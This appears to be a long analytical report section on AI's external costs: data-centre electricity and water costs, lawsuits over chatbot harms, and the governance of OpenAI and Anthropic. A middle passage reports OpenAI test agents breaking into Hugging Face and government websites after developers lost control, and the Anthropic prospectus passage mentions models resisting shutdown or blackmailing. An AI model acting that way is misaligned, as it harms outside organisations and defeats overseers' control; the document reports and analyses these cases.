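Experiments cannot show how much outsiders have lost in practice. The most complete measurements come from American electricity markets, where official monitors publish estimates of how much data centres add to the cost of power. Harm from AI products is harder to measure, and much of the evidence is allegations that no court has ruled on yet.

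### Electricity bills

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in 13 American states and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions, up to three years in advance, in which it pays power plants to be available when people need them. Electricity suppliers recover the cost from households and businesses. PJM's independent monitor estimates how much less these auctions would have cost without data centres. Over the last four, the difference came to $29.4 billion, or 46.2 per cent of the total, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The table breaks this down using the monitor's earlier figures, which the trade publication Utility Dive reported, and prices from The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*

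| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Attributed to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The year before, capacity had cost $28.92 per megawatt-day and $2.2 billion in total. A price cap held down the last three totals, so the falling amounts in the last column do not mean that data centres are becoming cheaper to serve. PJM estimated by simulation that the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap, according to Phillips in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*.

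Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction related to data centres that companies had not yet built. Customers therefore pay for planned data centres even if the companies never build them. In November 2026, consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it removed data centres from its forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026). PJM refused, arguing that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable. *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* (Phillips) reports that the monitor had warned the auction could add another $5 billion to $10 billion.

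The auction totals overstate what outsiders pay, because data centres buy capacity too and some suppliers fixed their costs in advance. But the effect on bills was large in some places. New Jersey's utility regulator said PJM's capacity prices were the main reason monthly bills rose by $22.67 to $28.02 in June 2025.

Data centres are also not the only cause of the price increase. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame the way PJM designs its auctions and models supply and demand. They estimate that modelling errors cost PJM's 66 million residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, or about $180 each. New Jersey's investigators, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), say in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* that data centres drive most of the expected growth in demand, but that obstacles outside the market keep new power plants from arriving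 fast enough. These explanations are compatible. If prices jump only when demand surges and supply cannot keep up, removing either cause would prevent much of the increase, so an analyst could attribute the same costs to both.

Press reports sometimes attribute far more to data centres than the monitor, Monitoring Analytics, does. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive 'irreversible' 76% electricity price spike* (2026) attributes the whole rise in PJM's wholesale price between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 to them. Over the first half of the year, the price rose by $38.34 per megawatt-hour, to $114.50. The monitor attributes $11.11 of the 2026 price to the effect of data centres on capacity auctions, equivalent to 29 per cent of the rise. Most of the rise came from the cost of electricity itself, which averaged $155 in January but between $40 and $48 from March to June. However,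 the monitor's figure leaves out anything data centres added to energy and transmission costs, as Utility Dive (2026) noted.

### Why a higher price is partly a transfer

Suppose households use 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity in an hour, and the most expensive plant needed to supply them costs $40 per megawatt-hour to run. Every plant receives that price, so households pay $40,000. A data centre then starts using another 100 megawatt-hours, which requires a plant that costs $50 per megawatt-hour to run. The price rises to $50 for everyone, so households now pay $50,000. The extra $10,000 goes to the owners of plants whose costs have not changed. The data centre pays $5,000, which covers the cost of running the additional plant.

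Economists call this a pecuniary externality, meaning an effect on outsiders that works only through prices. The households lose $10,000 and the plant owners gain the same amount, so the price change doesn't make society as a whole poorer. Factory smoke is different because nobody gains the health that the neighbours lose.

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) estimated how much data centres raise wholesale electricity prices, using a model of 23 regional markets. For each hour, the model runs the cheapest available plants until supply meets demand. By comparing results with and without data centres, the researchers estimated that data centres had raised prices by 6.9 per cent nationally by 2025 and by 15.0 per cent in northern Virginia. Roughly half of the extra money paid to generators was a transfer to plants that would have run anyway. The figures depend on the method. An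 earlier version of the study put the national increase at 2 to 6 per cent, and the researchers had to assume how heavily companies use their data centres because nobody publishes this.

A transfer still matters to a family that owns no shares in power plants. It would normally fade, because high prices encourage investors to build more plants, but it can last for years where new plants face long delays. Even so, the whole increase in a household's bill shouldn't be counted as an externality.

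Some costs of new data centres are losses to society as a whole, rather than money shifted from one group to another. In its latest auction, PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less than its reliability standard requires, which leaves every customer at greater risk of a power cut. New transmission lines also use up labour and materials, and the data centres that need them may not pay for them. In a complaint to the federal regulator, the office of Maryland's consumer advocate claims that PJM's rules assign the state's customers $2 billion in capital costs for lines that data centres require. The advocate says this adds about $1.6 billion to bills over ten years. "Hardly any of these data centers are located in Maryland," he said.

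### When data centres lower other people's bills

A new customer can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. If a town's power lines cost $100 million a year and its customers use 1 billion kilowatt-hours, they must pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover the lines. If a data centre uses another 250 million kilowatt-hours without needing new lines, that charge falls to 8 cents.

In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) found that this effect was the stronger one in the United States between 2015 and 2024. A 10 per cent increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4 per cent. They calculate that the growth in data centres between 2019 and 2024 cut the average household's rates by 6 per cent.

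Companies may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centres appear to lower prices even if they did not. To avoid this, Watten and colleagues predicted each state's data-centre growth from the length of interstate highway a 1947 plan gave it. They argue that, among states with similar populations and economies, the plan influenced where companies built data centres but had no other connection with electricity prices. The result depends on that assumption, but highways may also have shaped industry and housing in ways that affect the cost of power. Highway length also predicts data-centre growth only moderately well.

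The two sets of findings mostly cover different years. PJM's first expensive supply year began in June 2025, after Watten and colleagues' data end, and they warn that limits on new supply could reverse their result. Storrow (2026) reports in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* that American retail electricity prices rose 2.5 per cent faster than inflation in 2025, and suggests that the year may have been a turning point. Data centres therefore seem to have given other customers a benefit they did not pay for while the grid had spare capacity, and to have imposed a cost on them in regions where capacity ran short.

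### Promises to pay

In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy new power supplies for their data centres and to pay for grid upgrades, according to the American Public Power Association. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies "guarantee" that their data centres' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. The trade magazine POWER points out that the pledge has no binding means of enforcement and that the White House announced no independent audits, penalties or method for deciding whether a company has paid enough.

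A company could pay for every power line its data centres need and still raise its neighbours' bills by pushing up wholesale electricity prices. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models this effect. In the model, data-centre growth adds 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs, or 1.87 cents if data centres are exempt from part of the transmission bill. For a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, the increase is about $16 a month without the exemption and $19 with it. Most of the increase comes from wholesale prices and would remain if data centres paid their share of transmission. The promise to bring new power supplies addresses the wholesale cost, provided the plants are running by the time the data centres open.

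Who pays depends more on regulators than on the pledge. PJM plans a special purchase of new capacity to fill its shortfall, and its first proposal would have spread the cost across all customers in each zone. The federal regulator suspended the plan in September 2026, largely over who should pay. PJM's revised proposal ties the cost to the growth of large customers such as data centres. If the regulator accepts it, data centres should pay more of the cost of future capacity, but households would not get back what they have already paid.

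### Air and water

Air pollution from power plants is an externality in the strict sense, because people who live downwind breathe the exhaust whether or not the data centre pays its electricity bill in full. Kay and colleagues found that when data centres increase demand, grid operators turn to more expensive plants, which in many cases also pollute more. When companies cannot get enough power from the grid, they also burn fuel at the data centre, often in gas turbines. These generators may spare other customers higher electricity prices, but they move pollution closer to people living near the site. Kay and colleagues note that nobody publicly reports the size and use of on-site power sources, so outsiders cannot add up the pollution or estimate the medical costs it causes.

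Data centres also need water for cooling. Faivre and Cen argue that they generally use the same drinking water as residents, which may raise prices, reduce water quality or cause shortages. As with electricity, the outcome depends on local capacity. A town with plenty of water and a half-used treatment plant might gain from a large new customer that shares the plant's fixed costs. In a dry town, residents might have to pay for a new supply or go without, and a shortage is a real loss rather than a transfer. This argument explains how costs could arise but does not establish how much residents have paid.

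### Harm from use

Developers have documented some misuse of their own products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) cites an Anthropic report that describes people using its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake social media accounts. A company has little reason to invent such cases, so they are good evidence that the misuse happened. But they do not show how much the victims lost, or how much of that they would have lost anyway to criminals using older tools. Estimating the external cost requires both figures.

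Evidence of harm to mental health comes mainly from lawsuits. At least eight American states are suing OpenAI. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or attack others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, faces lawsuits alleging that its bots encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them.

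These remain allegations, and the central dispute will probably be over causation. Someone who confides in a chatbot before a suicide may already have been in despair, and a chat record cannot show what that person would have done without the chatbot. The number of lawsuits does not prove causation either, because lawyers file more claims once a few have attracted attention.

Many of the alleged victims were themselves users, though a child or a person in a mental health crisis may not recognise the harm and stop using the product. Other cases involve people who had no dealings with the developer. The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If the claim is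 true, OpenAI's conduct harmed people who could not have protected themselves by choosing a different chatbot.

### Harm from the companies' own tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies agree on the basic facts. The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, and Hugging Face reported no effect on other material that customers use, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but the public did not know who had caused it until OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own system was responsible.

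The damage to customers was therefore small, and the main cost was probably the clean-up. Hugging Face's investigators had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions to find out what the agents had done. A company in this position must also replace exposed passwords and keys, repair its systems and reassure its customers. Reports of the case don't estimate what this work cost or mention any payment from OpenAI to Hugging Face.

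OpenAI lost time when it paused some of its work after the incident. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safety. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two named defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, but it could count differently, and the profits at stake could be far larger. Penalties would go to public funds, not to the organisations the agents entered.

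The figure of 80 comes from Bonta's complaint, which says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these were cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. People whose records are on a government website have even less protection than a company's customers, because they cannot move their records elsewhere. The complaint names other incidents involving the code repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

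OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of the incidents by the time of the lawsuit, according to the complaint, which would mean outsiders did not know about roughly two-thirds of them. Many of these may have harmed nobody. But an organisation cannot claim compensation for an intrusion it has not discovered, and often only the developer can trace it. Uncertain detection kept DuPont's expected penalties low in the same way.

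OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesman also objected that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. If he is right, outsiders bear the costs of testing across the industry, not just at OpenAI, which strengthens the claim that AI companies push costs onto others.

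### Benefits that nobody pays the companies for

A full account of these costs has to subtract the benefits that outsiders and users get without paying for them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits", as NPR reports. Some of these benefits go to people who have never used a model, such as a patient whose doctor learned something from one. Others go to users who pay nothing, or who pay less than they would have been willing to.

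Such benefits are hard to measure because no money changes hands. If 100 million people each valued a free chatbot at $10 a month (these figures are invented), their unpaid benefit would be $12 billion a year, well above the $7 billion or so that data centres add to PJM's capacity charges in an average year. At $5 a month, the benefit would be $6 billion, less than the added charges. A full comparison would also need to include the harms above that nobody has priced. It is therefore unknown whether the net externality is positive or negative, and anyone who claims that AI companies take more from society than they give it, or the reverse, is guessing at these values.

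The net figure also measures only whether society is better off with the industry than without it, not whether a company takes enough care. If a developer could spend $5 million on isolating its tests and spare outsiders $20 million of expected losses, it should do so even if its models are worth trillions to their users, because the models would be just as useful afterwards. Users' benefits count against a precaution only when it delays or weakens the product. Those benefits also do not compensate the people who lose out. For example, a pensioner in Maryland who has never used a chatbot may pay for the power lines that supply one, but gains nothing when a student uses it for free.

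### Does talk of extinction hide these costs?

Some critics think that warnings about future catastrophe help AI companies avoid paying for present harm. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making. Tobacco companies used to fend off regulation by calling for more research into the harm they caused, but he argues that AI executives direct attention to what their systems might do one day. In 2023, while European politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, executives including Elon Musk called for a pause on new language models, which none of them observed. Later that year, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's language about extinction and praised its voluntary rules. She later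 pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI law.

Strauss and colleagues provide some evidence that AI companies neglect research on the problems their products cause in use. They examined generative AI research published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems of AI in use, such as misinformation, medical and financial advice, or persuasion. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. But the universities' share was only 6 per cent, so commercial motives cannot be the whole explanation. The companies own the data on how people use the models, which makes such research difficult for anyone else.

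The sequence of events Kayser-Bril describes does not establish a motive, and he doubts that the executives agreed on a secret plan. Warnings of catastrophe are a risky way to avoid regulation, since a government that believes them has reason to impose stricter rules. Anthropic also put such warnings in its share prospectus. Even if they are there to protect against lawsuits, they would be an odd thing to tell investors if the company only wanted to distract politicians.

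The choice between addressing present harm and preventing future harm is also less stark than it was in 2023. The attack on Hugging Face caused a documented loss to a company, and it was also an example of the loss of control that people worried about extinction had predicted. Reporting such incidents promptly would help victims recover their costs and help regulators judge the larger danger. Higher electricity bills and harm to teenagers have no link with extinction, and a policy aimed only at catastrophe would not address them.

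## Company documents and disputes over control

Whether investors make AI companies less careful depends partly on how they can influence a company. They can vote for directors, refuse to put in more money, or sell their shares and push down the price. A lower price also makes employees' shares worth less, and employees can then press managers too. Charters and prospectuses set out voting rights in detail, but the other kinds of pressure appear mostly in contracts and disputes.

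### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" business, whose first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit. The cap reduced the reward for extreme success, but below it investors gained from every extra dollar of profit, as in any company. The non-profit's board, which investors did not elect, controlled the business and had no duty to maximise its value.

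On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they stood to lose that money if the company collapsed.

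The employees may have acted from loyalty, or because they thought the board had behaved badly. Their financial interest favored the same choice, so nobody can tell how much it influenced them. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. The episode is therefore poor evidence that investors override safety, but much better evidence that a board holding all the votes can still lose a dispute if the staff can leave and take the business with them.

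### Funding that came with conditions

OpenAI needed far more money after 2023, and its new investors attached conditions. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, led an investment of up to $40 billion that could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. These terms gave investors no vote, but they put pressure on OpenAI to restructure, because a company that has planned its spending around $40 billion cannot easily give up half of it.

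In October 2025 OpenAI moved its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation and replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the company. California's attorney general secured terms that limit how much control could pass to investors. According to Stokel-Walker, a memorandum between the attorney general and OpenAI lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the company. Under the memorandum, the foundation's safety and security committee can also demand changes to safety procedures and halt a release that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

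Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers these terms stronger than earlier proposals, which would have limited the non-profit mainly to giving grants. But many directors sit on both boards, and she thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote. To stop a release, the committee would also have to overrule the chief executive, because OpenAI's safety framework lets him, or someone he designates, decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

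The foundation has its own financial interest in OpenAI, a stake worth about $325 billion at the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a decision in favour of safety reduced OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, the foundation would have $32.5 billion less for its charitable work. Its directors can outvote every investor, but they still have a financial reason to protect the company's value.

Investors might also undo the 2025 terms without a vote. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. This is a prediction, and it has not happened yet.

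OpenAI has so far put off its listing. Nairametrics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record-breaking IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that it instead raised $11 billion privately in November 2026. Altman has explained the delay by saying that public investors' expectations could compete with safety. His explanation deserves some weight because he heads the company and is talking about his own investors, but it also flatters him, and a company may postpone a listing simply because it can get money elsewhere. OpenAI still faces pressure from private investors. They set the terms that led to the restructuring, and a company that raises money every few months has to satisfy them each time.

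### Five classes of share at Anthropic

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Of the $81.3 billion raised, about $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing holders who sold some of their shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). Anthropic also received the $26 billion that it raised privately. The new shareholders got little power in return. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe the five classes:

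| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of directors | No |
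| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The prospectus states that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google cannot vote their Class N shares, but these convert to Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, who could then vote.

The founders also own Class A shares, which give them their wealth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, or about 1.7 billion in total. At the offer price of $83, these were worth about $141 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent, which would leave them with about $28 billion, or $4 billion each. They would then own roughly 2 per cent of the company and still control it, because the control they get from the Class F share is not reduced when they give shares away or when Anthropic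 issues new ones.

The founders decide by majority how to use the Class F share, with one vote each. If there is no majority, the share is voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so public shareholders could decide a matter that splits the founders. A founder who quits, dies or sells too many shares can lose their place, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* explains. The founders' control starts to lapse once there have been fewer than three of them for 90 days. The transition takes about three years, according to the Los Angeles Times.

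### What the trust controls

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Class F and Class A holders elect the other three: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, and one more. Before the listing, preferred shareholders, mostly investors from earlier funding rounds, elected the director in that third seat (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The early investors therefore lost the only seat they could fill by themselves when Anthropic went public.

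The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It has to act through the directors it elects, who are a majority of the board only if all four of their seats are filled. In early October 2026 one of those seats was vacant. loops notes that the remaining six directors could have split evenly and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the casting vote. If the trust's three directors had opposed a decision of his that his sister and the investors' director supported, he would have won.

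The trust is meant to have five trustees and had four at the time of the filing: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Zvi Mowshowitz, who analysed the prospectus on his blog thezvi, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who know little about AI would have to rely on the company to tell them how dangerous a model is. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls choosing five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped choose the first trustees, but trustees now elect their own successors.

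### How shareholders could end the trust

The trust's designers let a supermajority of shareholders overrule it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this power as a safeguard against the trustees' actions. The required supermajority grows over time because the designers expected the company to need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

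The details have been hard to establish. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, found that changing the trust's powers required a set threshold of shareholder votes and the consent of at least 75 per cent of the board. On a board of seven that means six directors, so any two of the four directors chosen by the trust could block the change. By October 2026 the charter also required the trust's consent before anyone could convert its special share into an ordinary one. loops concludes that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not then published.

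Outside assessments of the trust differ. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said the unpublished agreement might leave the trust with no real power, and cited OpenAI as a reason to distrust formal structures. An academic paper that Fortune described in June 2026 considered Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's. According to Fortune, one key difference between the two is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the trust.

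The listing changed who could do this. According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. That makes a takeover by outside shareholders unlikely, but it also means that the people whose decisions the trust exists to check could remove the check. The arrangement protects against shareholders forcing good managers to be careless. It does much less if the founders themselves become careless, or if they and their staff come to believe that they must beat a rival no matter what. One of the murkier questions, according to the Los Angeles Times, is what would happen if the trust's directors tried to correct founders who had lost their devotion to safety.

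### What the prospectus tells investors

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. SpaceX's took up 38 pages, as the Associated Press notes in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic says that advanced AI could threaten humanity, particularly if people misuse or weaponise it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It adds that models might resist being shut down or use blackmail, and that if AI helps build its successors, it could advance faster than the company can evaluate it. Anthropic also expects to suffer if another developer's model causes a serious accident, because the public might blame the whole industry, as it blamed the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island.

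Anthropic tells investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company thus accepts that the harm could exceed what it can insure, which bears directly on the judgment-proof problem.

Anthropic also tells shareholders that it may put its public purpose ahead of their returns. It warns that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" and that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities. For example, it says it has chosen not to build image and video generators, to save computing capacity for research and safety. That choice probably cost it some revenue, but it let the company concentrate on coding tools, which sell very well. These warnings make it harder for shareholders to complain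 when directors turn down a profit.

The prospectus also limits how much Anthropic will give up for safety. In September 2026 Amodei had called on AI companies to slow the pace of development. According to thezvi, Anthropic tells investors that it will admit embedded outside evaluators on its own, but that the rest of his plan has to apply across the industry. Thezvi also describes the company's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports its claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic gives competition, not its shareholders, as the reason it cannot slow down alone. Investors may well agree. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing, told Reuters that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". An investor who believes this has a strong reason to oppose a pause that lets a rival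 get ahead.

### Bills that do not fall when sales do

Anthropic's compute commitments put pressure on it too, and published totals for them differ widely:

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi | Cloud agreements in a draft prospectus, payable over seven to ten years, most of them non-cancellable |
| Roughly $500 billion | Los Angeles Times | Non-cancellable deals for chips and data-centre capacity in the October filing |
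| Roughly $800 billion | thezvi | Compute commitments in the October filing as a whole |
| Nearly $900 billion | Reuters, at the time of the listing | Computing spending promised to infrastructure partners |

The last figure comes from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The two smaller totals leave out much of what the larger ones include, and Anthropic kept signing and amending contracts during 2026, so the later figures should be higher anyway. Any total also mixes minimum amounts with maximum ones, because Anthropic owes Amazon "at least" $110 billion and SpaceX "up to" $120.5 billion.

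In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing, or about 55 cents for each dollar of its $16.3 billion in sales. If it delayed a model and lost $1 billion of sales, cutting its computing bill in proportion would save $550 million and reduce the loss to $450 million. If it had to pay for the capacity anyway, it would lose the full $1 billion. Fixed contracts therefore more than double the cost of that delay, whoever elects the directors. Anthropic could use the idle capacity for safety research, but that would not bring in money to pay the supplier.

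Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted capacity is available, which it expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is nearly half of Anthropic's revenue at the end of October, which was running at $81 billion a year, or $6.75 billion a month. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company acknowledges slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, because many of its infrastructure costs are fixed while customers mostly pay for what they use.

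Anthropic is not close to default, however. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The listing and the private placement add about $105 billion, for a total of about $237 billion before subtracting what it has spent since. That would cover the SpaceX and Amazon contracts in full, but less than a third of $800 billion, so in later years the company will need either much higher revenue or more money from investors.

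Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing capacity and access to customers, and all three compete with it. Anthropic warns that they could favour their own products on price or in the supply of computing. Amazon and Google could use this dependence to press Anthropic to change course, even if they have no votes.

### Shares as pay

Employees' shares give them a reason to care about the share price even if no outside investor speaks to them. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20 per cent of the shares held by staff who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion. By the listing its valuation had risen about 24-fold, although each share gained less because the company had issued many new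 shares. Many employees therefore hold shares worth far more than their salaries.

Employees also have bargaining power. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and earned about $6.6 million a year per employee, so losing a good team to a rival would be expensive. Staff could use this power to oppose a pause, as OpenAI's staff used theirs to bring back Altman. They could also use it to promote safety by refusing to work on a release they thought reckless. Owning shares makes such a refusal more costly to them, because a scandal that slows the company would also reduce their wealth.

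Executives face a similar incentive. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in shares and options, and Akey and Appel found that companies whose executives gained from a volatile share price responded more strongly to weaker liability. The founders' pledge reduces this incentive for them. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would cut the value of each founder's holding by about $2 billion, but $1.6 billion of that is promised to charity. A founder who cares about those charities still has a reason to want a high price. So do employees, whose votes through Class E shares depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Together with the company's own fund and its matching contributions, the pledges could provide $156 billion for philanthropy, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Many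 good causes would then also depend on Anthropic's commercial success.

### Founders who control other AI companies

Other listed AI developers protect their founders from shareholders but give no power to an independent trust. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. Such arrangements have become more common. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41 per cent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years.

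Google and Meta can also pay for much of their AI work from advertising, so they have less need than OpenAI or Anthropic to please the next group of investors. Meta's history suggests that shareholder pressure is not the main cause of carelessness, because if it were, these founder-controlled companies should be the more careful ones. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise the matter at its annual meetings. Some shareholders wanted more caution, and the founder's votes protected the managers from them. The activists were not typical investors, and social media is not frontier AI, but the case clearly shows that a company does not always become safer when its shareholders lose power.

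### How far the votes protect Anthropic

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, citing two people familiar with the plan, that the founders' special share was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. In shareholder votes, the share insulates them almost completely. No hedge fund can buy enough Class A shares to replace the board, and the founders could reject a takeover bid at any price. The directors may also legally weigh the public interest, and a majority of them draw authority from the trust rather than from the owners.

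In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who studies unequal voting rights, discusses with Frazier (2026) what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Voting rights alone cannot ensure this, because they stop outsiders from forcing the founders to act but do not oblige the founders to choose safety. Stokel-Walker adds that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

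Investors without votes can also pay less for their shares. Axios suggested before the listing that some might discount the shares because Anthropic has to balance their interests against a public purpose. If investors had paid 10 per cent less, the company would have raised about $8 billion less from the public offering. After the offering, a lower share price takes no cash out of the company, but it reduces what the company can raise from each new share and lets rivals offer staff more valuable stock. Founders with 50.1 per cent of the votes can choose to accept those consequences.

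For now, Anthropic could afford to pause work on new models for six months. If the pause cost it a fifth of its revenue at the October rate, it would lose about $8 billion, or between 3 and 4 per cent of the money it had after the listing. Its shareholders could not vote to block the pause. The founders' stated objection to pausing unilaterally is that a rival would get ahead, which would be true even if Anthropic had no outside shareholders.

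## Case histories: decisions on releases, training and safety policies

AI companies have held back models or stopped training several times since April 2026. At other times, insiders and reporters have accused them of cutting safety work short. A company that cared only about profit would also wait if the delay cost it less than the accidents it expected to avoid, so restraint is evidence of concern for other people only if it cost the company more than it could expect to save. Judging each case therefore requires knowing what the company gave up or risked, who pressed for the decision, who would have borne the harm, what settled the matter and how reliable the source is.

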